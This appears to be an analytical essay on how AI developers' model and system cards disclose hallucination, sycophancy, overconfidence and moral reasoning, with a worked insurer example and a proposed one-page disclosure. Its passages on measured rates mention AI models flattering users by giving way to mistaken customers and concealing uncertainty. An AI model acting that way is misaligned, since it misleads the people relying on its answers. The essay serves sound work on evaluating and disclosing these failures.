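*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face as of October 1, 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. Using a program that looked for keywords typical of each standard section, the study found a training section in 74.3 percent of the cards but a limitations section in only 17.4 percent. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39 percent had a limitations section.

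Liang and colleagues also sorted the sentences in these sections by topic. In the top 100, 89.2 percent of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as that the model was "not intended for production", and about half discussed weaknesses of the model itself, compared with only 27.2 percent in the full sample. A few statements were specific, such as one developer's warning that a summary might leave out anything after the first 1,024 tokens of a text. An insurer who read this would know not to use the model to summarize a forty-page policy.

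These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In January 2026, Chae, Kim and colleagues searched the documentation of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) for words related to safety, and reported the results in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). All but two models had a card, and 376 had fields specifically about safety. The three most common subjects were information security, weapons of mass destruction and harmful bias, so false statements were not among them.

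The amount of safety documentation depended mostly on the developer. Meta and Google used more of the keywords than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. Popularity explained less than 1 percent of the variation, so a deployer can't assume that a widely used model is well documented. Chae and colleagues also criticized many safety sections for relying on broad disclaimers instead of describing the tests or the failures the developer had observed.

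For *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej read only ten cards, but much more closely. They compiled 43 requirements for documentation, mostly from guidelines on AI ethics, and checked each card against them. A European Commission checklist covered 34 of the 43, and the 2019 model card proposal covered 20. Five cards that earlier studies had praised covered 13 requirements between them, and five cards for models then trending on Hugging Face covered 11. The cards described limitations and risks only superficially, for instance by noting that the model might be biased.

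Ten cards are a small sample, especially since they include a speech recogniser and an image generator. One researcher did most of the coding in each round. None of the 43 requirements mentions hallucination, sycophancy or calibration, so the study shows little about how developers treat those subjects.

### Scores for frontier developers

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang tried to automate the reading of model documentation in *AI Transparency Atlas* (December 2025). Their program searches the web for a model's documentation on each item of a checklist. Three language models then label each item as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the program uses the majority label. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

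Hallucination accounts for four of the checklist's 100 points and sycophancy for two. The checklist has no item for overconfidence or moral reasoning, so a developer that published nothing about any of the four failures could still score 94. The 50 models lost 124 of the 200 points available for hallucination, more than on any other item except deceptive behavior.

Mamirov and colleagues also examined 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90 percent covered the model's architecture and test metrics. Many mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage. This variety suggests that keyword searches like the one by Liang and colleagues miss some limitations that developers put under unusual headings.

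Among the developers, xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 percent. The result for xAI is hard to reconcile with *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), in which xAI scored 14 out of 100 and tied for last place. The index assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators. Seven companies reported on their own practices, and the researchers compiled the other six reports from public information.

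The two scores disagree partly because they measure different things. The index has 34 indicators about the resources behind a model, such as training data and computing power, while the Atlas gives most weight to safety. The index score is also for an older xAI model, Grok 3. The Atlas score still looks too high, because *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) describes Grok 4.6, released eight months after the Atlas, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation in a card. Mamirov and colleagues do not report checking their program's labels against those of human readers, so it is unclear how often the program gives credit for thin material.

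The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six and Anthropic five. Changes to the index may explain some of the overall fall. The team changed the indicators and made several stricter, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent to 30 percent, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. For OpenAI at least, the decline fits a longer trend, since Afridi and colleagues found that it has published less technical detail about its newer models.

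For deployers, the index's most relevant finding is that companies published many test results but often too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the test questions may score much higher on them than on an insurer's own questions. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found somewhat more information about such overlap in Anthropic's card than in the OpenAI and Google cards it reviewed, but outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results.

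Campsie and colleagues, who write for the newsletter Free Systems, looked only at leading models. In September 2026 they collected 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words and tried to condense each into a summary the size of a Pokémon card. They found that some developers reported dozens of measurements and others a handful. Even when two companies reported the same benchmark, they might have used different subsets of tasks or reasoning settings.

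The Free Systems website now has cards for 28 models from nine companies. The cards are small, which favours results that fit in a single number. The GPT-6 Astra card, for example, opens with scores for interactive games and advanced mathematics, which would be of little use to an insurer.

### What a count misses

Suppose three developers write the following about false answers:

- The model may hallucinate.
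- We have not tested how often the model hallucinates.
- When a policy did not answer the customer's question, the model invented an answer in 3 percent of 2,000 replies.

A keyword search counts all three as mentions of hallucination. An insurer could use only the third to estimate how many problems to expect, though the second would at least show that it needs to run its own test. Google's standard sentence about hallucinations is of the first kind, and it would pass any survey that records only whether the subject appears.

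The number of completed sections can be misleading too. Liang and colleagues found 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, but model-building software had apparently written 542 of them automatically, so the count largely reflected how many developers used that software.

Mamirov and colleagues partly address the problem by distinguishing "detailed" from "mentioned", and the Stanford team made its indicators stricter so that companies would earn points only for useful information. But a detailed statement can still omit what a particular reader needs. Three pages about a trivia test may earn full marks without helping an insurer that will use the model to read policies. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a system for presenting published test results, acknowledges a related weakness in its own completeness scores. They measure how fully a developer has documented a test,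 "not the rigor of the underlying evaluation".

Judging whether a statement is informative takes time and requires having a particular reader in mind. Researchers could do this for ten cards, but hardly for 32,111. The large surveys are therefore most useful for showing which subjects developers omit, and are much weaker evidence that developers cover the remaining subjects well.

### Three developers and four failures

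The table shows what the cards and technical reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclose about the four failures. "Measured rate" includes test scores as well as percentages, and the brackets name a model whose document contains the disclosure. "Nothing found" means that no separate test or warning was found, though one may exist.

| Developer | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Overconfidence | Moral reasoning |
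|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Measured rate (Mythos 5.1, September 2026) | Measured rate (Mythos 5.1, September 2026) | Measured rate (Mythos 5, June 2026) | Nothing found |
| Google | Words only (Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026) | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| OpenAI | Measured rate (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Measured rate (GPT-5, August 2025) | Measured rate (GPT-4, March 2023) | Nothing found |

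Table cells with the same label may report very different measures. For overconfidence, Anthropic counts the unverified guesses made when staff used its model, while OpenAI measures calibration error on multiple-choice questions. Because the measures differ, these figures would not help an insurer choose between the two companies.

OpenAI's calibration figure is for a model more than three years old, and its more recent cards cover only related behaviour, such as concealing uncertainty. Google's row would look slightly better if it included Google Cloud's warning about overconfidence, which is not in a card. The last column would change only if it included related subjects such as political balance or Anthropic's score for "admirable behavior".

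### Omissions that recur

Even where a developer publishes a rate, the card often lacks information that a deployer would need to use it. The same gaps appear again and again:

- Rates for ordinary use are scarce. OpenAI has replaced its rate for factual errors with results on flagged conversations. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.
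- Few figures distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. The closed-book test that Anthropic uses gives a wrong date the same weight as a wrong drug dose. OpenAI's newer factuality test doesn't separate them either.
- Results in other languages are often missing. Anthropic's behavioral audit, for example, is mostly in English.
- Developers seldom report how accuracy changes during long conversations. Google once warned that Gemini 3 Pro might get worse over several turns, but gave no figure. In its test on flagged conversations, OpenAI grades one new reply per conversation, which doesn't show whether the tenth answer is less reliable than the first.
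- Many results have no uncertainty range. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) describes reporting of the variation between repeated runs as "rare" in model cards. Google gave two releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro factuality scores about two points apart without indicating whether chance could explain the gap. Anthropic did better with Mythos 5.1, whose small decline it described as within the margin of error.
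- Human baselines for these failures are also rare. OpenAI had people check the grader in its GPT-5 factuality test, but didn't report how many errors people would have made in answering the same prompts.
- Tests disappear between releases. Anthropic's false-premise test, Google's factuality score and OpenAI's sycophancy results are all missing from some later cards.

Without an uncertainty range, a deployer can easily make the wrong decision. Suppose one model gives false answers to 50 of 500 questions and another to 40 of a different 500. The rates are 10 and 8 percent, but the 95 percent range for the difference runs from about 1.5 points in favour of the first model to 5.5 points in favour of the second. A deployer that saw only the two rates might pay more for the second model and get no improvement.

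Human baselines can change a decision just as much. The insurer may reject a model that makes a serious error in 6 percent of its replies, but if the call centre makes one in 9 percent of its replies to similar questions, the model may be an improvement. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that a human baseline should specify who took part, how expert they were, and what tools and time they had. Otherwise a company could compare its model with beginners who had no access to the policies.

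### Why tests change or disappear

Developers most often cite saturation as the reason, meaning that strong models all score close to the maximum. If two models score 99 and 99.5 percent on 200 questions, they differ by one answer. OpenAI made its safety tests harder for this reason. Campsie and colleagues agree that harder tests help, but point out that they also interrupt comparisons between releases.

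Saturation is a good reason to add a harder test, but less of a reason to drop the old one. A developer wants to know which of its models is best, while a deployer may only need to know that a model is good enough, and a score of 99 percent on a relevant test would be reassuring. If a later model fell to 95 percent, a company that had stopped running the test wouldn't notice. Saturation also doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped reporting its rate for typical conversations, which was still well above zero.

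Changing the grader can also make later scores incomparable with earlier ones. Developers have good reason to replace a grader model when a better one becomes available, but Costa cites research showing that the same replies can then receive different scores. If the old grader found four errors in 100 replies and a stricter one finds six, the tested model's error rate appears to rise by 50 percent although its replies are identical. This may have happened with OpenAI's two sets of figures for GPT-5 Thinking.

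Scores on an old version of a test can be hard to convert into scores on a new version. Costa compared two versions of METR's time-horizon test, which measures tasks by how long they take people and estimates the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Across seven systems that METR had tested on both versions, a doubling of the old score corresponded to a new score about 2.3 times as high. A developer therefore couldn't convert the old scores by multiplying them all by the same number. Costa estimated that reliably detecting smaller distortions would take around 30 systems, more than most developers could easily retest.

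Developers may also have practical reasons for withholding details. If they publish their test questions, later models may be trained on them. Simula found that some of Anthropic's main results depended on internal software, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Google saves work by publishing a fuller safety report only once per model family. A company could still publish an error rate with a short description of the test.

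Commercial incentives probably explain many of the remaining omissions. Mamirov and colleagues suggest that documentation is expensive, can reveal valuable information to competitors, and requires knowledge that is spread across teams. Wan and colleagues noticed that five of the largest developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all scored in the middle of their index. They suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a very high one.

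The evidence that customers reward better documentation is weak. In November 2022, Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular Hugging Face models with little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. In one batch, average weekly downloads rose by 29 percent, while downloads of similar models without new cards did not change significantly. In the other batch, which overlapped with Thanksgiving, the new cards had no clear effect. Even the first result shows only that people prefer documented models to undocumented ones. A company deciding whether to publish a high hallucination rate faces a different problem, because its competitors could quote the figure without publishing their own.

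## Proposals for disclosures that deployers can act on

Several proposals would have all developers fill in the same form, which would make it less risky to publish a high error rate. A few rules already require some of this documentation. But a standard form can still produce information that nobody uses, as regulators in other industries learned long before model cards existed.

### When information changes a decision

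In 1997 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes early research which found that restaurants with high grades took in more money and those with a C took in less. Hygiene also improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

Public reporting of hospital errors did much less good, although more was at stake. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. But often only an expert could tell an error from an unavoidable complication, some records were kept in county courthouses, and most patients chose the hospital their doctor or family suggested.

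Fung and colleagues studied eight American disclosure systems and concluded that information works when it becomes part of people's existing routine for making a choice. Users must see value in the information, which usually means having a real alternative. Its format, timing and location must suit the decision, and users must understand it. Labels on hazardous substances at work had little effect partly because workers couldn't easily move to a safer job.

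These conditions define "decision-useful" more exactly. An insurer choosing a model has alternatives, and it decides once before signing a contract and again before moving to a new version. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came too late for anyone who adopted the preview on its first day. Anthropic put its count of unverified guesses in the wrong place, a chapter on catastrophic risks. Most claims managers would not know what an expected calibration error of 0.074 means.

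Information can also change a decision for the worse. Fung and colleagues give the example of a shopper who uses nutrition labels to choose cookies low in calories but high in saturated fat. The labels affected the shopper's choice but didn't reduce the risk of heart disease. Likewise, a deployer that picks the model with the lowest sycophancy score may get one that doesn't correct its mistakes when a customer rightly points them out.

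Developers also have to notice how buyers respond. If an insurer rejects a model because it invents policy clauses, but the developer assumes the price was too high, the next model may be cheaper and invent clauses just as often. The insurer can easily tell the developer why it rejected the model.

One objection is that hardly anyone reads long disclosures. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined 18 policies and found that the information disclosed was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its audience. *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) accepts that most ordinary investors don't read the documents that investment funds must publish. But based on interviews with mutual fund professionals, it concludes that the duty to disclose also protects investors through its effects inside the fund.

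Something similar could happen at an AI company, since a developer that must report how often its model invents clauses must first test for it. The interviews are only suggestive, because people who prepare disclosures have reason to think their work matters. Deployers are also better placed than small investors. An insurer about to sign a large contract can pay somebody to read 200 pages, though that person will still have trouble if the relevant figure is missing.

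### Studies of people using model cards

*Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of how people use model cards. The researchers interviewed ten experts in fields such as machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, then 20 analysts who used models at work but had no formal training in machine learning. Participants thought aloud as they explored different kinds of card. The example cards shown to the experts described a model that classifies text as positive or negative.

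All ten experts had seen some form of model documentation, but only six knew of model cards. One said the standard card resembled a summary of an academic paper. Another wanted less formatting and more interpretation: "Help me understand why this matters." A third pointed out that people without training don't know which questions to ask of a model.

Crisan and colleagues proposed a card that lets readers try the model on their own sentences and compare its training data with their own data. They found that such features, if well designed, helped orient analysts without specialist training. With such a card, the insurer could learn more by trying the model on 50 of its own customers' questions than from an average score on somebody else's.

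Other studies look mainly at the cards. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found company-published cards for only 28 models. Many were shallow, and the researchers judged that current cards did little to standardise decisions, one of the purposes Mitchell and colleagues had given them. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 cards for popular models on Hugging Face. Twelve explicitly covered intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse, and 17 included sample code. Popular models may have better cards because they attract more careful developers, so the study can't show that the cards' content made the models popular.

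*Navigating Uncertainties* (2025) asked developers, who write the cards, how they decide what to disclose when a test has no stable right answer. Anyone reporting on moral reasoning would face the same problem. An earlier study, summarised in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), found that developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented.

None of these studies measured whether a card changed a decision to deploy a model. The experiment by Liang and colleagues came closest, but it counted downloads, and people never deploy many of the models they download.

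A more direct experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask 100 purchasing managers to choose between two models for the same job, giving half of them the developers' current cards and the other half a page of error rates for that job. They would record each manager's choice and planned checks, then test both models on the job. The tests are needed because the page could change managers' choices for the worse.

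### New kinds of card

*Evaluation Cards* tries to make published scores easier to interpret. Its system collects results from leaderboards, developers and independent testers, and attaches four signals to them: whether the settings needed to repeat the test are available, how completely the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether different reports are comparable.

The system also records exactly what a score refers to. For example, GPT-5's 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. Readers can choose a research view with the technical settings or a plain-language summary that includes what the test measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

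The team applied the system to 101,955 results, of which 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 181 groups of results, several organisations had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of those groups their scores differed by more than the project's 5 percent threshold. A buyer who sees a score from only one developer therefore has good reason to want one from another organisation.

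The 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists whom the designers interviewed were generally positive, but the designers had not yet systematically tested how well people could use the cards. The system doesn't grade models. A single grade, like the letter in a restaurant window, would be simpler, but it suits restaurants better than general-purpose models. Diners all want clean kitchens, whereas an insurer and an app that suggests pet names want different things from a model. The greater limitation is that the system can organise only published results, so the insurer can't use it to find out how often a model misreads a policy if nobody has run that test.

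*Fairness Cards*, which *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* proposes, would make developers disclose more about how they test for bias. The card has eight mandatory fields:

- the model and the system around it
- intended use
- the harms considered
- the groups compared
- the test procedure
- the metrics and pass marks
- attempts to reduce bias, and their side effects
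- monitoring after release

Under the test procedure, a developer would describe its prompts and rewordings, how many times it repeated them, and whether it counted refusals. Under metrics, it would name the model or instructions that scored the replies.

An experiment in the paper shows why these details matter. The researchers collected 3,200 replies from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to prompts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. When the prompt asked the model to continue a story, 23 percent of replies about the worst-affected group contained stereotyped words. When it asked for a personnel memo, 4 percent did. An auditor who flagged anything above 5 percent would have failed the model on the stories but passed it on the memos. Even with the same prompts, the rate ranged from 9.4 to 12.5 percent across random seeds.

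The fields on prompts, repetition, refusals and scoring would work just as well for hallucination or sycophancy. A model might correctly answer a clearly worded question about carpets but get it wrong when it appears in the middle of a long complaint.

The paper concedes that developers could game the card by choosing flattering prompts, and that filling it in could become a formality. It argues that the card at least makes the choices visible. This helps an auditor who knows what a harder prompt would look like, but probably not a claims manager. Private questions, such as those Artificial Analysis uses, offer stronger protection. An insurers' association could publish 100 sample questions and keep another 1,000 private.

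Chae and colleagues propose a safety card for open-weight models. It would record where a model's safety behaviour came from, the results of its safety tests, and which other models influenced it, for example by generating text for its training. They want developers to combine the card with an acceptable use policy and a licence that makes the policy binding, since a card alone can't settle who is responsible for what. Only 106 of the 500 models they examined came with such a policy. A deployer that buys a modified version of an open model would benefit most from the card, because it could see whether tests of the original are likely to apply.

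In 2020 Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians using a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The label included accuracy figures, directions for use, and warnings, including one against using the program in intensive care without further evaluation, because nobody had tested it on patients there. One page can cover a program that only predicts sepsis, but a developer of a general-purpose model would need a separate page for each common use, and could start with the uses its customers buy the model for most often.

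### What existing rules require

Four sets of rules bear on what a deployer can expect to receive, though they say little about the four failures.

| Rule | Application | Coverage of the four failures |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | Since August 2025 | "Limitations" in general |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Accuracy and performance limits, for high-risk systems |
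| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | None |
| US budget office memo | Since December 2025; lapses in December 2027 unless extended | Truthfulness and uncertainty |

The European Commission's *Article 53* contains the EU duty most relevant to the insurer. A developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that build it into their own AI systems enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. This would cover the insurer if it built its own chatbot. The developer must also document its test results, but it only has to give them to the authorities, on request, not to customers. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks.

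The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what providers must disclose at a minimum, including the model's intended tasks, release date, number of parameters, maximum input size, and information about its training data. The list doesn't include error rates or known failures, so it doesn't require a provider to tell an insurer using the model how often it makes things up. Providers still have a general duty to explain limitations, and a customer could argue that saying the model "may" hallucinate doesn't fulfil it. The Commission can also amend the annex as technology develops, without a new law, and adding a field for measured failures would be a modest use of that power.

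*Article 13* is more demanding, requiring suppliers of high-risk AI systems to give deployers instructions that contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information." DATUREX's *Art. 13 AI Act* lists what these instructions must include, such as accuracy, performance limits, foreseeable misuse and the human oversight required.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days earlier. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in employment or credit assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for the other main group, AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The insurer may never benefit, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing for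 life and health insurance, and a chatbot that explains home and travel policies does neither.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a short report on each new model, including its intended uses and supported languages, and may put this report in a system card. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, but an error such as an invented insurance clause falls far below the law's threshold for these.

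The US government has gone further in its own purchasing. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo dated December 11, requires federal agencies buying a language model to ask for its acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guides, and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the memo for its own purchases.

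The memo sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which touches on hallucination and overconfidence. "Ideological neutrality" concerns partisan bias rather than moral reasoning. The memo doesn't mention sycophancy.

The compulsory request is weak because a vendor can satisfy it with any existing card. Google's card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has one sentence on hallucinations, would presumably be enough. But agencies may also ask for scores on honesty or accuracy for "ambiguous versus straightforward questions". This is close to what the insurer needs, since customers often ask ambiguous questions, which tests seldom include. A private company needs no law to include the same request in its own tender.

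### The insurer's calculation

Suppose the insurer's model gives 10,000 answers a month, 5 percent of them contain an error, and staff who review the answers before they go out catch 60 percent of the errors. The number of wrong answers that reach customers is

10,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.60) = 200 a month.

The insurer can use this calculation to decide how much a better model is worth. If a competing model has an error rate of 4 percent, 160 wrong answers get through instead of 200. If that model costs £3,000 more a month, the insurer pays £75 for each error it avoids. That is cheap if a typical error leads to a disputed claim, but expensive if it leads to a second phone call.

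Current cards supply very little of this.

| Input | Who can measure it | Nearest figure in a card |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a month | Insurer | None needed |
| Share of answers with an error | Developer, then insurer in a trial | Anthropic's results on a legal benchmark and on closed-book questions |
| Share of errors that are serious | Developer and insurer | OpenAI's rate of major errors in everyday use, last reported for GPT-5.2 |
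| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Insurer | None |
| How errors vary with the model's confidence | Developer | OpenAI's plot for GPT-4, from 2023 |

The insurer therefore has to run a trial. If it checks 400 answers and finds 20 errors, its best estimate of the error rate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3.3 to 7.6 percent. With the same reviewers, that range means 130 to 300 wrong answers would reach customers each month. A developer could narrow the range at low cost by testing thousands of similar questions once for all its deployers.

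No developer can measure the 60 percent of errors caught in review, because that share depends on the insurer's staff. Twenty errors are too few to estimate it well. The insurer could plant 100 known errors among the answers that staff review and count how many they find. These should be confident, plausible errors, since Anthropic's examples suggest that reviewers are most likely to miss those.

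### A one-page disclosure

The page below shows what a developer could publish for one common job, answering customers' questions from a supplied document. The model and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product tested | Version 2.1, medium effort, standard safeguards, no web search; system prompt published |
| Test | 2,000 customer questions, each with the full text of a home or travel policy |
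| Replies with a false statement | 100 of 2,000 (5.0%; 95% range 4.1 to 6.0%); 20 were serious, such as a wrong statement about cover |
| Policy answers the question | False statement in 52 of 1,600 replies (3.25%); declined to answer in 64 (4%) |
| Policy doesn't answer it | False statement in 48 of 400 replies (12%) |
| Long conversations | Error in 5% of first replies and 9% of tenth replies (300 conversations) |
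| Customer disputes the answer | Gave way to 6% of customers who were wrong; refused to correct itself for 15% who were right (500 disputes of each kind) |
| Stated confidence | 90% or more: 1,400 replies, 2% with an error. Lower: 600 replies, 12% with an error |
| Moral questions | Opposite advice when reworded: 14 of 200. Overlooked harm to a third person: 36 of 200 |
| Change since version 2.0, same test | False statements down from 6.1%; refusals to correct itself up from 11% |
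| Not tested | Languages other than English; photographs; policies over 80 pages |
| Advice | Send replies below 90% confidence to staff. Don't use the model to decide claims |
| Scoring | A model from another company, checked by two claims handlers on 300 replies; 100 sample questions published |

Only the entry on moral questions has no close precedent in developers' cards. The developer doesn't have to say what the right advice is, only that a reply shouldn't overlook the neighbour downstairs.

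The usual objection to such a page is that rates don't transfer from one use to another, and the insurer's own rate won't be exactly 5 percent. But the page gives separate rates for questions that the policy answers and questions that it doesn't, and the insurer can combine them in its own proportions. In the test, a fifth of the questions had no answer in the policy. If the insurer's share is *u*, its expected error rate is

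*u* × 12% + (1 − *u*) × 3.25%.

If a tenth of questions are unanswerable, the estimate is that about 4.1 percent of answers would be wrong after review, or 165 a month. If two-fifths are unanswerable, it rises to 6.75 percent, or 270 a month. The estimate assumes that the insurer's policies are about as clear as those in the test, and a short trial would show whether they are. The page is not relevant to a company that wants the model to write advertisements.

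The confidence figures could reduce the insurer's review work. About 3,000 of its 10,000 monthly answers would fall below 90 percent confidence, and these would contain about 360 of the 500 errors. If staff reviewed only those answers and still caught 60 percent of the errors in them, they would do less than a third of the reading, but 284 wrong answers would get through instead of 200. If the extra time per answer let them catch 85 percent, 194 would get through.

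Developers' lawyers may object that detail creates liability. A customer who finds errors in 8 percent of replies might cite a published error rate of 5 percent in a claim against the developer. The worry has some basis, since the US memo advises agencies to make their transparency requirements material to payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. A developer can limit the risk by describing the figure as the result of a dated test under stated conditions, which is a much narrower claim than a promise about the customer's own results. Withholding the figure is also risky. A developer that knew its model invented answers to 12 percent of unanswerable questions, and told an insurer only that it "may" do so, would have to explain the omission if the figure came out in court.

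A cautious developer could start by giving the page to customers in confidence. The insurer would then see it before signing the contract, and the figures would stay out of competitors' advertisements, though outsiders couldn't check them. The insurer could ask for the right to repeat the test and to receive a new page before each version change. It could also ask every developer bidding for the contract to fill in the same 13 fields, then begin its own testing with any left empty.
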